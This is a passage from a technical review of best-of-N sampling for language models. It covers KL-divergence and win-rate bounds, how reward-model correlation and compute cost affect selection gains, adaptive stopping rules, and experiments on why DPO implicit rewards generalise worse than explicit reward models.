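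$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \log\big(N u^{N-1}\big)\, du \;=\; \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The formula gives about 0.64, 1.83 and 3.17 for N = 4, 16 and 64. It also gives the 1.2 and 5.2 that Stiennon and colleagues reported for best-of-8 and best-of-512.

For a language model, this formula is only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Researchers had long treated it as exact. The formula is exact if quality varies continuously, so that no single answer has a positive probability, and it is close if the N draws are unlikely to contain the same answer twice. If no answer has a probability above $\delta$, the formula is too high by at most $2N(N-1)\delta$. For N = 16 and answers no more likely than one in a million, the error is at most 0.0005.

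The error can also be large. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Best-of-16 returns the better one almost every time, and the KL divergence cannot exceed $\log 2$, or 0.69, but the formula gives 1.83. The win rate cannot exceed 0.75 if a tie counts as half a win, because half of all fresh draws are the same better answer. So N/(N + 1) is also an upper bound.

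### From win rates to quality

A win rate does not reveal how much better the selected answer is. That depends on how quality varies among the base model's answers. If it follows a normal distribution, the best of N lies on average a fixed number of standard deviations above the mean:

$$m_N = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\, N\, \varphi(z)\, \Phi(z)^{N-1}\, dz$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution. Numerically, $m_N$ is 1.03 for N = 4, 1.77 for N = 16 and 2.34 for N = 64. It never exceeds $\sqrt{2 \log N}$, and reaching 3.24 takes 1,000 candidates.

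When answers are either right or wrong, best-of-N with a perfect score picks a right answer whenever at least one candidate is right. The probability of this is called coverage. If each candidate is independently right with probability $p$, coverage is $1-(1-p)^N$. The last row of the table uses $p = 0.05$.

| | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of beating a fresh draw | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
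| KL divergence (upper bound) | 0 | 0.64 | 1.83 | 3.17 |
| Expected quality, in standard deviations above the mean | 0 | 1.03 | 1.77 | 2.34 |
| Coverage | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.96 |

Coverage rises much faster than the other measures because the model is usually wrong here, so a single correct draw changes the outcome. But the formula applies to one problem at a time, and using the average $p$ of a whole test overestimates coverage. Suppose the model solves half the problems with probability 0.10 per draw and can never solve the other half. The average is still 0.05, but coverage over the whole test is 0.41 at N = 16, not 0.56, and it can never exceed 0.50.

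### A score that is only correlated with quality

Real scores make errors. A simple way to include them is to assume that, among the base model's answers to one prompt, score and true quality are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$. Measure both in standard deviations from their means. Joint normality then implies that a candidate with score $s$ has an expected quality of $\rho s$. The selected candidate has the highest of N scores, which averages $m_N$, so

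$$\text{expected gain in true quality} = \rho\, m_N$$

| Correlation | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.03 | 1.77 | 2.34 |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 1.41 | 1.87 |
| 0.6 | 0.62 | 1.06 | 1.41 |
| 0.4 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.94 |

With $\rho = 0.6$, it takes about 16 candidates to match the gain from four with a perfect score. With $\rho = 0.4$, even 64 are not enough. The three reward models that Jinnai and colleagues compared with their gold standard had rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.40, so the bottom row may be close to practice.

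Reward-model benchmarks usually report accuracy instead of the correlation $\rho$. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines accuracy as the share of answer pairs that the reward model puts in the same order as the true reward. If the score and the true reward are jointly normal, the accuracy on random pairs of candidates is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$. An accuracy of 70% then corresponds to a $\rho$ of 0.59, and 80% to 0.81. Raising accuracy from 70% to 80% increases the gain by 38% at every N, compared with 33% from quadrupling N from 16 to 64.

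This calculation doesn't depend on where the score comes from, so an implicit and an explicit score with the same $\rho$ give the same gain for the same N. A difference in $\rho$ can outweigh a large difference in N. For example, if one score had a correlation of 0.6 on some task and the other 0.4, best-of-16 with the first would beat best-of-64 with the second, whichever of them was the implicit score.

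The model makes the strong assumption that the score correlates with quality among candidates for a single prompt. A score can correlate well with quality across a whole dataset because it is higher on easy prompts, and still be useless for choosing between answers to the same prompt. The model also assumes that the benchmark pairs resemble the candidates. Razin and colleagues warn that benchmark accuracy can mislead when the answers a system actually scores differ from those in the benchmark.

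The model also assumes that the score is as informative about extreme candidates as about ordinary ones. As N grows, the selected candidate comes from further into the upper tail of the score, where a real score may be less informative. With constant $\rho$ above zero, more candidates always help, so the model cannot reproduce the fall in true quality seen at large N in some experiments.

### Whether the scale of the score matters

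The implicit score's scale depends on $\beta$ and on how far training moved the tuned model. Two models that barely differ give log-ratios close to zero, and such small differences in score are a problem for reinforcement learning. Razin and colleagues prove that if a reward model gives nearly equal rewards to the answers a language model is likely to write, training improves the language model very slowly, even if the reward model ranks every pair correctly. The minimum training time scales as the variance of the reward to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to a thousandth raises the minimum tenfold.

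Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so it avoids this problem. A score that orders every pair of candidates correctly always selects the best of the N candidates. A reward model can therefore work poorly for reinforcement learning and still be ideal for selection. However, the guarantee covers only perfect rankings. Two imperfect scores with the same accuracy can give different best-of-N results if one misorders the best candidates and the other misorders the worst.

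### How close selection comes to the best possible

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) derives the distribution with the highest possible win rate for a given KL divergence from the base model. This distribution multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by a factor proportional to $e^{cu}$, where $u$ is the answer's percentile and $c$ sets how strongly higher percentiles are favored. Best-of-N multiplies it by $N u^{N-1}$, which gives almost the same trade-off between win rate and KL divergence. At N = 2, where the gap is largest, best-of-N wins 66.7% of comparisons and the optimum at equal KL divergence wins about 67.6%.

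This result assumes that quality is continuous, with no ties, and it uses the true reward both to select the answer and to judge it. If the score is faulty, best-of-N is nearly optimal for the win rate as measured by that score.

How close best-of-N comes to the optimum also depends on whether the goal is win rate or average reward. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) measures average reward in an example with three possible answers, where the best answer has a probability of 5% and a reward several times higher than the others. In this example, best-of-N gets a clearly lower average reward than the best achievable at the same KL divergence until N reaches about 50. Beirami and colleagues measured win rate in another three-answer example, and best-of-N came very close to the optimum.

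A low KL divergence is only a proxy for leaving the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged, and it can be a poor one. Gui and colleagues found in their own experiments that models with similar measured KL divergence differed widely in the length of their answers.

### Long answers

The gains so far are measured in standard deviations of quality. If quality varies less among long answers, a gain of the same number of standard deviations is a smaller improvement in quality. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* analyzes an extreme case in which an answer consists of $m$ independent symbols, each with a reward between 0 and 1, and the answer's reward is their average. When $m$ is large, most answers have rewards close to the mean, and the probability that an answer's reward exceeds the mean by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. To have a reasonable chance of finding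 such an answer, N must be at least on the order of $e^{2m\varepsilon^2}$.

Raising the average symbol value by 0.1 requires an N of at least about 7 with 100 symbols, 3,000 with 400 symbols and 500 million with 1,000 symbols. If each symbol is worth 0 or 1 with equal probability, the standard deviation of the average is 0.05 for 100 symbols and 0.025 for 400. Best-of-16 with a perfect score then raises the average by roughly 0.09 for 100 symbols and 0.04 for 400.

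Selecting each symbol separately avoids the problem. If a symbol is good with probability $\mu$, the best of $n$ draws is good with probability $1-(1-\mu)^n$, which is the coverage formula. This probability doesn't depend on the length of the answer. With $\mu = 0.5$, two draws per symbol raise the average reward from 0.5 to 0.75. But this method requires a score for every symbol instead of one for the whole answer.

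The paper states that real language models satisfy neither assumption. Tokens depend on each other, and the quality of an answer is not the average quality of its tokens. One good idea early in a proof can improve everything after it, so quality need not average out. The implicit score is a sum over tokens, but each term depends on all the tokens before it, so the exponential law does not carry over to it either. The calculation still helps explain why some methods select block by block. Beirami and colleagues note that blockwise selection generally reaches similar trade-offs between reward and KL divergence with a tenth of the candidates.

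### Repeated answers and temperature

If the base model often repeats itself, N draws contain fewer than N useful candidates. A model with 16 equally likely answers produces on average about 10 different ones in 16 draws, and the model cannot produce more than 16 however large N becomes.

Beirami and colleagues' bounds express the same effect using two probabilities. The win rate falls short of N/(N + 1) by at most (N − 1)/2 times the probability that two draws are identical. As N grows, the win rate approaches 1 minus half the probability of the best answer. If the base model gives the best answer 30% of the time, the selected answer can win at most 85% of comparisons, counting ties as half a win. This effect is typical of short factual questions. When a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters answered "What is the capital of France?", the KL formula was already well above the true value at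 N of about 20.

These bounds account only for exact repeats, so two answers that differ in a few words count as distinct even though their quality is nearly the same. In the normal model, near-duplicates reduce the standard deviation of quality, and the gain shrinks in proportion. If the standard deviation halves, best-of-64 gains only about as much as best-of-5 did before.

Lowering the temperature makes both kinds of repetition more common. Suppose a question has three one-token answers with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the least likely is the best. Sixteen draws include it 81% of the time. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, which lowers the best answer's probability to 0.019. Sixteen draws then include it only 26% of the time.

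A higher temperature can also lower the average quality of the draws, so it is not always better. In an invented example, raising the temperature lowers mean quality by 0.2 and increases the standard deviation of quality from 0.5 to 0.7. The wider spread adds $0.2\,\rho\, m_N$ to the gain, so the change helps only if $\rho\, m_N$ is above 1. This condition is met at N = 4 with a perfect score and at N = 16 with $\rho = 0.6$. With $\rho = 0.4$, the higher temperature still does harm at N = 64. The best temperature depends on both N and the score, so comparing two scores at one fixed temperature may favour one of them.

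### What each candidate costs

Each candidate requires one generation, plus one scoring pass for an explicit score or two for an implicit one. With models of the same size, implicit scoring therefore takes twice as much compute. The effect on total compute depends on how much generation uses.

Yuan and colleagues measured this on mathematics problems, using scoring models with about 8 billion parameters. The table gives total GPU time, with generation time set to 100.

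| Base model | Generation only | With an explicit score | With an implicit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 100 | 201 | 302 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 100 | 171 | 242 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 100 | 111 | 122 |

The whole procedure took 50% more time with the implicit score than with the explicit one when the base model was the smallest, but only 10% more when it was the largest. With the small models, scoring took a large share of the time even though reading a finished answer is normally much faster than writing it. This is probably partly because Yuan and colleagues generated answers with vLLM, a program built for fast generation, but scored them with a general-purpose library. Faster scoring would reduce the difference in time between the two methods.

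The correlation model gives how much higher the implicit score's correlation must be to match the explicit score on the same budget. With the Mistral generator, a budget that covers 16 candidates with implicit scores covers 24 with explicit scores. This raises the expected maximum from 1.77 to 1.95, so the implicit score needs a correlation about 10% higher. With the 70-billion-parameter generator, explicit scoring allows only between one and two extra candidates, so a correlation 2% or 3% higher is enough.

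Dropping the reference model would remove the second pass. When Yuan and colleagues dropped it at selection time, best-of-64 accuracy changed by no more than 1 percentage point for any of the three base models. Their scoring model came from Llama 3.1 Instruct, which had already had preference training, and they recommend dropping the reference model only for strong starting models like this.

A server with free capacity can generate all the candidates at once because they are independent, so waiting time differs from total GPU time. The user waits for the longest answer, which tends to be longer when N is larger. On a full server, some candidates have to queue, which adds to the wait.

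### Stopping when an answer is good enough

With a fixed N, sampling continues even after an excellent answer arrives early, and it stops even when all N candidates are poor. The alternative is to draw one candidate at a time and stop at the first whose score passes a threshold. Beirami and colleagues analyse this method under the name rewind-and-repeat. If a share $w$ of the base model's answers passes the threshold, the method needs $1/w$ draws on average, and the accepted answer beats a fresh draw from the base model with probability $1 - w/2$.

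With an average of four draws, the threshold rule has a win rate of 0.875, compared with 0.80 for best-of-4. With 16 draws, the figures are 0.97 and 0.94. The threshold rule matches best-of-40 with an average of 20.5 draws, about half as many. But it moves further from the base model. Its KL divergence is $\log(1/w)$, or 1.39 at an average of four draws, about twice that of best-of-4. Which rule is better therefore depends on whether computation or closeness to the base model matters more.

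The difficulty is setting the threshold, because neither log-ratios nor rewards learned from pairs are comparable across prompts.

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, change the training data to fix this. Their labellers can reject all the answers, and the reward model learns to score each answer relative to rejection, so a score above zero means the answer is acceptable for that prompt. The program draws small batches and stops once the best score is positive or it has drawn 32 candidates. This made generation over 22% faster on average than always drawing all 32. The test was small, with a 270-million-parameter language model continuing film reviews and a sentiment classifier with added noise standing in for the labellers. Stopping at the first batch with an acceptable answer also loses some of the quality of a full best-of-32.

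Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, keep an ordinary reward model and estimate percentiles instead. Drawing candidates one by one saves generations but makes the user wait for each in turn, so their method uses at most two batches. After the first batch, it estimates the percentile $u$ of the best answer so far and calculates how much a second batch of $N_2$ candidates would be expected to improve it:

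$$\frac{N_2}{N_2+1} - u + \frac{u^{N_2+1}}{N_2+1}$$

For a second batch of eight, the expected improvement is 0.104 if the best answer so far is at the 80th percentile and 0.009 if it is at the 95th. If eight more generations are worthwhile only for an improvement above 0.04, the program continues in the first case and stops in the second. It also sets the size of the second batch by choosing the $N_2$ whose expected improvement most exceeds the minimum needed to justify that many generations.

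The program also counts waiting time against drawing more samples, and predicts it from how long the first batch took. A slow first batch suggests a busy server, so the program requires a larger improvement before it continues. It estimates the percentile with a regression trained on the scores of other prompts, because a direct estimate from the first batch's scores tends to be too high and would make the program stop too early.

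Jacobson and colleagues simulated the method with four language models, three reward models and two sets of prompts, using 960 scored answers for each prompt. When waiting time was not penalized, the method needed 10.1% fewer generations than best-of-40 to reach the same reward percentile. With the true percentiles it would have needed 25.0% fewer, so estimation error removed more than half of the possible reduction. Being able to stop after any single draw could have reduced generations by 48.75%, which also follows from the threshold rule.

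When waiting was also penalized, the reduction in the combined penalty ranged from zero to 28.2%. It was largest where batch duration grew in proportion to batch size and the penalty for waiting was high. In the intermediate setting, which Jacobson and colleagues consider the most typical of real servers, the reduction was only 2.6%. In that setting, a version that ignored the first batch's duration did slightly worse than plain best-of-N.

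The waiting times came from a formula rather than a live server. The rewards were the reward models' own scores, so the savings are not evidence about true quality. Jacobson and colleagues also state that they used AI tools to write most of the simulation code and did not review all of it line by line.

Other adaptive methods divide a fixed budget among many prompts, giving more candidates to those where extra draws should help most. This suits a large overnight job but doesn't help when a user is waiting for an answer to a single question, because there are no other prompts to take budget from.

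## Why the two scores rank the same answers differently

The implicit score needs a second scoring pass, so it is only worth using if it ranks answers somewhat better than the explicit score. Since 2024, controlled comparisons on preference pairs have mostly found that it ranks them worse, at least when the answers are unlike its training data. This is puzzling because the two scorers can share a starting model, training pairs and penalty. One explanation is that an implicit scorer has to learn to write good answers, which is harder than judging them. Another is that its training attaches reward to particular words. The evidence favours the second explanation, but some results do not fit it.

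### The gap on unfamiliar answers

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained both kinds of scorer from three language models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B). They trained each scorer on one of three preference datasets (UltraFeedback, Chatbot Arena or HH-RLHF), then measured its pairwise accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on pairs from five others.

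The two scores did about equally well on held-out pairs from the training dataset, with the explicit score ahead in 52% of the runs. On the other datasets, the explicit score was ahead in more than 90% of the runs, and the implicit score's accuracy was lower by 3 percentage points on average and by 7 at most. With the larger Gemma trained on HH-RLHF, the implicit score was more accurate on HH-RLHF itself (75.3% against 71.7%) but less accurate on the other datasets (66.3% against 68.3%).

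A new dataset changes both the prompts and the answers. Lin and colleagues separated the two changes in smaller tests with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma. In one, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts and had Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) write new answers. In the other, they trained the scorers on summaries of Reddit posts and then used them to rank summaries of news articles. The explicit score did better in both tests.

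The small Gemma trained on Chatbot Arena was a partial exception. Its implicit score was about 1 point more accurate than its explicit score on two of the five other datasets. On RewardBench, a collection of test pairs for chat, safety and reasoning that Lambert and others released in 2024, the implicit score averaged 60.1% and the explicit score 56.3%. When the model was trained on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF instead, its explicit score was 6 to 7 points more accurate on RewardBench.

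The original RewardBench study compared DPO models with trained classifiers, and later researchers cite it as early evidence of the gap. But Lin and colleagues point out that such benchmarks do not control the models' training data, so a difference between two entries may be unrelated to how each computes its score.

A more recent benchmark, *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), also shows a gap. It gives reward models four answers to the same question in different styles, with a prompt written so that only one style fits. For example, a casual explanation of armed robbery fits a request for a talk to teenagers. The explicit Tulu 3 scorer picked the fitting answer in 62.7% of pairs, and the implicit one, which has the same 8-billion-parameter backbone, did so in 55.4%. Guessing would give 50%. Zhou and Li used both models as published, so this comparison is less controlled than Lin's.

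### Does a judge have to be able to write?

DPO raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, so an implicit scorer seems to have to learn to produce good answers, while a reward model only has to recognise them. Recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one, just as most people can check a completed sudoku faster than they can solve it. Several groups suggested in 2024 that this might explain the gap.

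*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization*, a 2025 workshop paper, reports experiments indicating that generating a good answer is generally harder than telling good from bad, and that a model needs more capacity to fit the DPO objective than to fit an explicit reward. The paper also attributes part of DPO's difficulty to its use of individual token probabilities, which makes learning inefficient when the vocabulary is large and most of its tokens are rare. It proposes dropping the log-softmax, which turns the network's raw outputs into log-probabilities, and computing the score from the raw outputs instead.

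Razin and colleagues, in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, reject the first part of this argument. They prove that an implicit score can separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly while the tuned model remains almost unable to write a right one. They construct such a model by increasing the reference model's probability of every correct answer by the same factor, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. All correct answers then have the same log-ratio, which is higher than that of every wrong answer.

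Suppose the reference model solves a problem once in a billion attempts, and tuning makes each correct answer 20 times as likely. Correct answers then have a log-ratio of about 3 and wrong ones about 0, so best-of-N would pick a correct candidate whenever there was one. Any factor above 1 would also rank correct answers above wrong ones. But even with a factor of 20, the tuned model would solve the problem only once in 50 million attempts.

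This shows that such a scorer exists, but not that ordinary training finds it. Razin and colleagues therefore tested a task in which checking is easy and finding is believed to be hard. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. They generated 1,000 training networks and 200 test networks with ten points each, paired a valid route with an invalid one for each network, and trained both kinds of scorer from Pythia, a model with 1 billion parameters. On the test networks, the implicit score reached an accuracy of 0.993 and the explicit score 0.980. When the researchers sampled one route from the tuned model for each training and test network, not a single one was valid. (A random ordering of ten points traces a given cycle about once in 181,000 tries, so luck would not have helped.)

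This refutes the claim that an implicit scorer must be able to generate answers to judge them well. The claim about capacity is harder to settle. In the larger experiments by Razin and colleagues, both scorers fitted the training pairs about equally well, with accuracies above 99%, but the explicit score still did better on most new chat answers. Difficulty in fitting the data cannot explain that gap. However, the experiments used at most 2,000 training pairs, which is few for a model with a billion or more parameters, so a shortage of capacity might still matter with far more data.

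Generation may also matter in determining whether DPO or reinforcement learning produces the better chat model. Swamy and others argued in 2025 that it matters, and Razin and colleagues accept that this is possible. For best-of-N, however, only the tuned model's accuracy in judging answers matters.

### What one training step changes

Razin and colleagues derive the alternative explanation by working out how one training step on one preference pair changes the score of another answer. To simplify the problem, they keep the hidden states fixed, so only the last layer learns. This layer is the linear head for the explicit score and the table of token weights for the implicit score.

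Let $y_w$ and $y_l$ be the preferred and rejected answers in the training pair and $\bar{y}$ the new answer. The explicit score of $\bar{y}$ changes by

$$\eta\, g\, \langle h_{\bar{y}},\; h_{y_w} - h_{y_l} \rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $g$ is a positive number that is larger when the scorer is more wrong about the pair, and each $h$ is the hidden state after the whole answer. The words of the answers enter only through these hidden states. If the preferred answer has the hidden state (1, 0), the rejected one (0, 1) and a paraphrase of the preferred answer (0.9, 0.1), the inner product is 0.8 and the paraphrase gains almost as much as the preferred answer itself, whose inner product is 1. Hidden states tend to encode meaning, so a reward for one answer spreads to others that mean the same.

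For the implicit score, the change is a sum over every combination of a token in the new answer and a token in the training answers. For the preferred answer, each term is the inner product of the hidden states just before the two tokens, times a coefficient

$$\kappa = \mathbb{1}[a = b] \;-\; p(a) \;-\; \bar{p}(b) \;+\; \sum_{v} p(v)\, \bar{p}(v)$$

Here $a$ is the token in the new answer, $b$ is the token in the training answer, and $p$ and $\bar{p}$ are the tuned model's next-token probabilities at the training position and the new position. The first term is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. The rejected answer contributes terms of the same form with a minus sign.

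Suppose that at both positions the model assigns probability 0.5 to "yes", 0.4 to "sure" and 0.1 to some third word. The last term is then 0.42. If the preferred and new answers both contain "yes", $\kappa$ is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.42 = 0.42. If the new answer contains "sure" instead, $\kappa$ is −0.4 − 0.5 + 0.42 = −0.48. When the contexts are similar, the inner product is positive, so rewarding "yes" lowers the score of an answer that says "sure". Probabilities add up to 1, and a good synonym is a likely word in the same place, so it loses probability when the rewarded word gains it. For the same reason, penalising "no" can raise the score of "never".

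Razin and colleagues also prove an extreme version for single-token answers, again with fixed hidden states. On any pair of tokens absent from the training data, the implicit score has an accuracy of exactly 0.5, however long training lasts, because both tokens start with a log-ratio of zero and the difference between their log-ratios never changes. The explicit score eventually ranks such a pair correctly if the direction in hidden-state space that best separates preferred from rejected training answers also separates the two new ones. Dropping the log-softmax, as the workshop paper proposes, would not help the implicit score here, because with single-token answers the normalisation cancels within each pair.

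Real scorers train all their weights and rank long answers, so an experiment tested the prediction on four small language models. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The preferred answers expressed agreement in fixed phrases such as "A truthful reply is yes", and the rejected answers expressed disagreement. Both kinds of scorer learned to rank these phrases perfectly. The phrases were then replaced with paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope". The explicit scores still ranked every pair correctly. The implicit scores ranked only about 2% of pairs correctly, when guessing would get about half right, so the implicit scorers had learned to rank the paraphrases backwards.

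### Paraphrases, translations, mathematics and code

That test used a handful of stock phrases. For a more realistic test, Razin and colleagues trained both scorers on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. They started from six instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and repeated each run with three random seeds. They used GPT-4.1 to reword the test answers with as little overlap with the original wording as possible, or to translate them into French or Spanish. They checked 40 of the paraphrases by hand and found 39 valid. They also tested the scorers on mathematics and code. The table gives average pairwise accuracy in per cent.

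| Test pairs | Explicit score | Implicit score |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, original answers | **75.2** | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | **68.7** | 57.9 |
| UltraFeedback, in French | **64.5** | 61.6 |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | **66.2** | 61.2 |
| Mathematics, from RewardBench | 51.3 | **73.7** |
| Mathematics, from RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 |
| Code, from RewardBench | 75.4 | **83.0** |

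The explicit score did better than the implicit score on all four chat sets, as the token explanation predicts. But rewording the answers lowered both scores by almost the same amount, 6.5 points for the explicit score and 6.7 for the implicit one, and translation narrowed the gap. If sensitivity to wording fully explained the difference, we would expect the gap to widen. Razin and colleagues reply that ordinary test answers already use different words from the training answers, so the harm appears before any rewriting. That is reasonable, but it means the chat results fit the explanation without testing it very strictly.

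Training on mathematics gave a much clearer result. After training on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, both scores reached 97% accuracy on held-out pairs from the same source. On RewardBench's mathematics pairs, which the researchers regard as similar content in different wording, the explicit score reached 98.8% and the implicit score 51.5%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. However, the datasets may differ in more than wording, and the comparison covers only these two.

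The implicit score did better on code in both experiments, by 8 points after training on chat and by 14 after training on mathematics. Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. Both scorers gave the two answers in a code pair unusually similar scores, which suggests that the answers were nearly alike. If so, a score built from individual tokens might reflect a small but decisive difference more easily than one built from a single summary of the whole text. This explanation is a guess that the experiments did not test.

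Experiments with Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) ruled out two simpler causes. The gap remained when the reference model was removed from the implicit score, and when the explicit score was based on the average of all the answer's hidden states instead of the last one. Generative verifiers, which also score with a token probability, behaved like ordinary reward models on reworded chat. This suggests that the weakness comes from using the probabilities of the answer's own tokens, not from using token probabilities in general.

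On familiar data, Lin and colleagues found that the two scores performed equally well, while Razin and colleagues found a gap of more than 10 points on UltraFeedback. Training set size is a likely reason for the disagreement, since Lin's scorers were trained on about 100,000 UltraFeedback samples. A larger training set contains more of the words in test answers, which should help a scorer that learns word by word. The 10-point gap probably overstates the difference between scorers trained on a full dataset.

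### Training the log-ratio at every token

If the problem lies in how training shapes the log-ratio, a different training objective might reduce it. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies math solutions labeled right or wrong. It argues that the usual objective constrains only the log-ratio's total over the whole solution, so many ways of distributing that total over the tokens fit the labels equally well, including ones that reward formatting.

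Their method keeps the log-ratio but trains it on every prefix of a solution. For each prefix, it multiplies the average log-ratio per token by $\beta$ and trains the result to be high if the full solution reached the right answer and low if it did not. This resembles the FUDGE value model, but with a log-ratio instead of a new output layer. The original derivation does not support averaging per token, but averaging makes sense here because training fits the average directly.

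The researchers tested the scorers on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step in solutions whose format differs from the training data. They measured F1, which is high only if a scorer both finds errors and accepts correct solutions.

| Starting model | Explicit score | DPO implicit score | New implicit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 38.2 | 27.8 | **39.1** |
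| Qwen3, 8 billion | 45.3 | 42.4 | **45.6** |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 27.3 | 27.5 | **34.0** |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 37.7 | 31.9 | **38.3** |

The older implicit score did worse than the explicit one with three of the four models, and the new training closed the gap in all three cases. A log-ratio can therefore do as well as a separate output layer on this task. ProcessBench differs in format and does not involve ranking whole answers, so it does not show that the new score is more robust to paraphrase. When Gao and colleagues used the scores for best-of-N on solutions from the model that had supplied the training data, the older implicit scores were already close to the explicit one.

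### From pairs to the top of the pool

Nearly all of this evidence concerns pairs of answers, while best-of-N depends only on which candidate ranks first. In principle, a score can order most pairs correctly and still select the worst answer, or order barely half of them correctly and select the best. Sixteen candidates form 120 pairs. If a score orders them all correctly except that it puts the worst candidate first, it gets 105 pairs right, an accuracy of 87.5%, but best-of-16 returns the worst answer. If a score puts the best candidate first and orders the other fifteen at random, its accuracy averages only about 56%, but best-of-16 always returns the best answer.

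In practice, pairwise accuracy and success at picking the best answer can agree closely. Zhou and Li also counted how often each scorer ranked the fitting answer above all three others. The explicit Tulu scorer did so for 39.3% of prompts and the implicit one for 31.1% (guessing gives 25%). If scores were normally distributed with equal spread, the pairwise accuracies alone would predict about 38% and 30%. The eleven models in their main comparison also rank in the same order on both measures, though Zhou and Li warn that high pairwise accuracy need not mean good selection. However, their candidates came from several language models writing in assigned styles, which gives a more varied pool than one base model answering the same prompt repeatedly.

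The effect of the accuracy gap on best-of-N has so far only been inferred. Averaged over Lin's nine combinations of model and training set, accuracy on unfamiliar datasets was 66.3% for the explicit score and 63.5% for the implicit one. In the normal model of the previous section, these accuracies correspond to correlations with true quality of 0.49 and 0.41, so selecting with the explicit score would give about a 19% larger gain in quality at every N. Best-of-9 with the explicit score would match best-of-16 with the implicit one. The calculation treats test pairs as if they were random candidates for one prompt and ignores errors in the human labels, which lower both accuracies.

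The size of the gap should also depend on where the candidates come from. Preference datasets often pair answers from different language models, which can differ in style and overall competence. Candidates from one base model share a style and differ in details such as wording and whether a particular step is right. If the wording varies more than the quality, a score that is sensitive to particular words will sometimes rank a weaker candidate higher because it contains a phrase that training rewarded. This follows from the token explanation, but none of these studies measured it in a pool of candidates.

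Lin and colleagues had a small Gemma model write eight answers to each prompt, used either the explicit or the implicit score to pick the best and worst, trained the model on that pair with DPO, and then repeated the process. After two rounds, the model's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit score and to 11.1% with the implicit one. The explicit score's choices were evidently more useful for training. But this doesn't directly show which score picks better answers, because the training also depended on the worst answer of each eight, and the win rate measures the retrained model's answers rather than the ones the scores picked.

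## Best-of-N comparisons on sentiment, summarisation and chat

The explicit score was modestly more accurate at ranking pairs of unfamiliar chat answers. Two papers from 2024, by largely the same researchers, come closest to testing whether this carries over to best-of-N. Zhou and colleagues used only implicit scores in their method, weak-to-strong search. A few months later, in work on a method called integrated value guidance, Liu and colleagues compared implicit scores with explicit ones from a value model.

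The explicit score's win rate on chat was about 2 percentage points higher. But most of that evidence comes from a search method related to best-of-N, and the two papers together allow only one nearly matched comparison of the scores in best-of-N itself.

### Film reviews and summaries with a known reward

Both papers start with tasks that have a gold reward. In one task, a model must continue a film review positively, and in the other it summarises a Reddit post.

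For the reviews, the gold reward is the logarithm of a sentiment classifier's probability for "positive" minus the logarithm of its probability for "negative". A text rated 99% likely to be positive scores 4.6, and one rated 50% scores 0. For the summaries, the researchers trained a gold reward model from Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) on the human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. Validation accuracy was 92.8% for the classifier and 73.6% for the summary model, which is about as high as one could expect for summaries given how often the human labellers disagreed.

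Liu and colleagues then used the gold models in place of human labellers. They drew the label for each pair of answers at random, using Bradley-Terry probabilities from the gold models, and trained the scorers on these noisy labels. Every scorer was a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, which was very small for 2024. For the implicit score, they used a DPO-trained GPT-2 and the same model before DPO. For the explicit score, they trained a reward model and then a value model from GPT-2.

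The scorers ranked 16 candidates for each of 1,000 test prompts, and the gold model evaluated the selected answers. Zhou and colleagues drew candidates from two larger GPT-2 models and from Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues used only GPT-2 models, with 345 million to 1.5 billion parameters, because part of their method requires a shared vocabulary.

In one printed example, the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 continued a review that began "While I don't consider myself". An ordinary sample rambled about a boxing film and got a gold reward of 0.49, which corresponds to a 62% probability of being positive according to the classifier. The sample with the highest implicit score out of 16 was about Star Trek and got a gold reward of 3.75, or 98%.

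### Selecting chunks instead of whole answers

Best-of-N must generate every candidate in full, including those that start badly. Zhou and colleagues therefore introduced chunk-level beam search, which selects among unfinished answers during generation. Its settings are the number of unfinished answers to keep (W), the number of continuations to draw for each (K) and the length of a continuation in tokens (L).

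1. Start with W empty answers.
2. Draw K continuations of L tokens for each of them from the base model.
3. Score the resulting WK beginnings and keep the W highest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until all the kept answers are complete, then return the one with the highest score.

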